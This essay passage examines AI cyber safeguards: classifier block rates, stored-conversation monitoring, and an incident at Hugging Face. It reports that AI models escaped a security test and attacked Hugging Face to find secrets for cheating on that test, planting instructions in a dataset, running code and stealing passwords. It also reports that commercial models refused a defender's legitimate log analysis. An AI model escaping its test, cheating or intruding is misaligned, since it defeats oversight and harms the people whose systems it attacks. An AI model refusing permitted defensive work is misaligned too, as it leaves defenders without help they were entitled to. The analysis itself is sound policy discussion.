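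Better classifiers would reduce the number of people who need to apply. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, as Help Net Security reports. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 must have been for cybersecurity, because

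0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

Most of the blocked requests seem to have come from people who write and defend software. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, someone using an employee's stolen password might ask nothing suspicious in any one session. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic therefore stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies to all its Fable and Mythos models, and automated systems search the stored data for signs of harm.

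Storing conversations lets a company catch more misuse without refusing more requests, but some customers lose privacy. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans, so the rule changed nothing for them. It affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store what they send or receive. Many banks, hospitals and law firms have legal duties that make it hard to let another company hold their data.

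The rule also deprived the public of some independent information about Fable 5. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning, keeps some of its questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and it requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than leave secret questions on Anthropic's servers for a month. The foundation could still test models the rule didn't cover, and it published verified scores for Opus 5 in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

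On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*:

- The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys.
- Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or stolen passwords.
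- The systems send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and supplies the staff to check the warnings. A bank's staff may judge its employees' work better than Anthropic could, but they are less able to notice when the same attacker is also using accounts at three other companies. Separate storage may make such links harder to find.

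The system still wasn't generally available by early December. Until it is, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal work. The classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can later search these customers' records for patterns of misuse that emerge over many exchanges.

Anthropic introduced the data retention requirement before the June suspension, even though it made the company's best public model hard to use for some of its most valuable customers. A firm that cared only about near-term sales probably wouldn't have done this. Anthropic then dropped the requirement after commercial pressure. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes pushback from businesses and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. The Stack also reports that OpenAI introduced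 a similar policy on customer-held data a month before Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have been willing to lose some business for better monitoring, but not to keep the requirement until its replacement was ready while a competitor offered customers better terms.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Refusals can harm defenders most during an attack. In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacker hid instructions in a dataset, ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines, stole passwords and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

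Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial language models blocked the company's attempts to use them to investigate an attack. The company wanted to reconstruct the sequence of events from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

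The disclosure didn't name the commercial models. Fortune (2026) reports that a later account from Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. This kind of false positive is hard to prevent. Anthropic's classifiers for its later Opus models check everything the model reads, including files, so a log of an attack can trigger a block even when the user's question is harmless. If the company exempted files from the check, attackers would put their requests in files.

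The harm in this case is easy to exaggerate. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, writes that switching to another model delayed the response. Hugging Face reported no delay and said that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also preferred to keep the stolen passwords in the log on its own machines, so a self-hosted model had an advantage unrelated to refusals. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

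But Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, since running open-weight models is its business. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations couldn't make the same switch at short notice. Buying the necessary processors can take months, and few security teams have people who know how to run a large model. Talos suggests several cheaper arrangements, including a gateway that detects a refusal and sends the request to a smaller model the company controls. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real attack material before they need them, and to keep a local model ready.

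Trusted access could have a similar effect if a company applies in advance. Defense Access covers incident response, but a two-day wait is too long when an attacker needs only a weekend. Every organisation that might be attacked would have to apply beforehand, and small ones without security staff are the most likely to forget. The problem also extended beyond Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models.

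### Whether attackers can use open models instead

Critics of strict safeguards argue that criminals don't need the protected models. Cisco Talos writes that attackers can choose an open-weight model that refuses far less, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or one whose safety training has been removed. It says state-backed groups did this after commercial providers banned them. On this view, safeguards slow down only the defenders. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders made a related argument in an open letter during Fable 5's suspension. They said the ban had taken a tool away from defenders while GLM-5.2 took its place.

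The argument is strong for tasks that open models already do well. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the examples from Amazon's report, so Fable 5's refusal to find them protected nobody from an attacker who had Kimi. The engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 got his flaw fixed, but a criminal could have used the same model to look for it.

It is weaker for tasks that only the strongest models can do. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the real bugs that Mythos found. These results come from Anthropic and its partners, and the first compares two Anthropic models. They suggest that a leading model can still find flaws that other models miss, but they don't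 measure how many months behind open models are.

Attackers' behaviour also suggests that open models aren't a perfect substitute. Anthropic has seen misuse by people who stole business customers' credentials. They would have had less reason to take that risk if a free model had served them equally well, though a stolen account also provides computing at someone else's expense. OpenAI later traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models, which had got out of a security test and were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on it. The attack therefore doesn't support the critics' argument in the way it first seemed to.

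Suppose a new model enables a kind of attack that would cause $30 million of damage a month, and open models will match it in six months. Safeguards that stop every such attack prevent at most $180 million of damage. If attackers could do 40% of that damage with weaker tools, the benefit falls to $108 million. After six months the safeguards prevent almost nothing but still block just as many honest requests. A company should therefore guard a new ability strongly at first and relax the safeguards as open models catch up. Anthropic did something like this when it allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities but kept blocking exploits.

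The delay is more useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find flaws with successive Claude models, and its engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. If Mozilla fixes a flaw during the delay, open models can't later help anyone exploit it in up-to-date copies of the browser. Defenders have fewer such fixes for biological threats. Six months is enough to fix a lot of software but probably too short to develop and widely distribute a new vaccine, so safeguards against biological misuse would need to provide a much longer delay to achieve as much.
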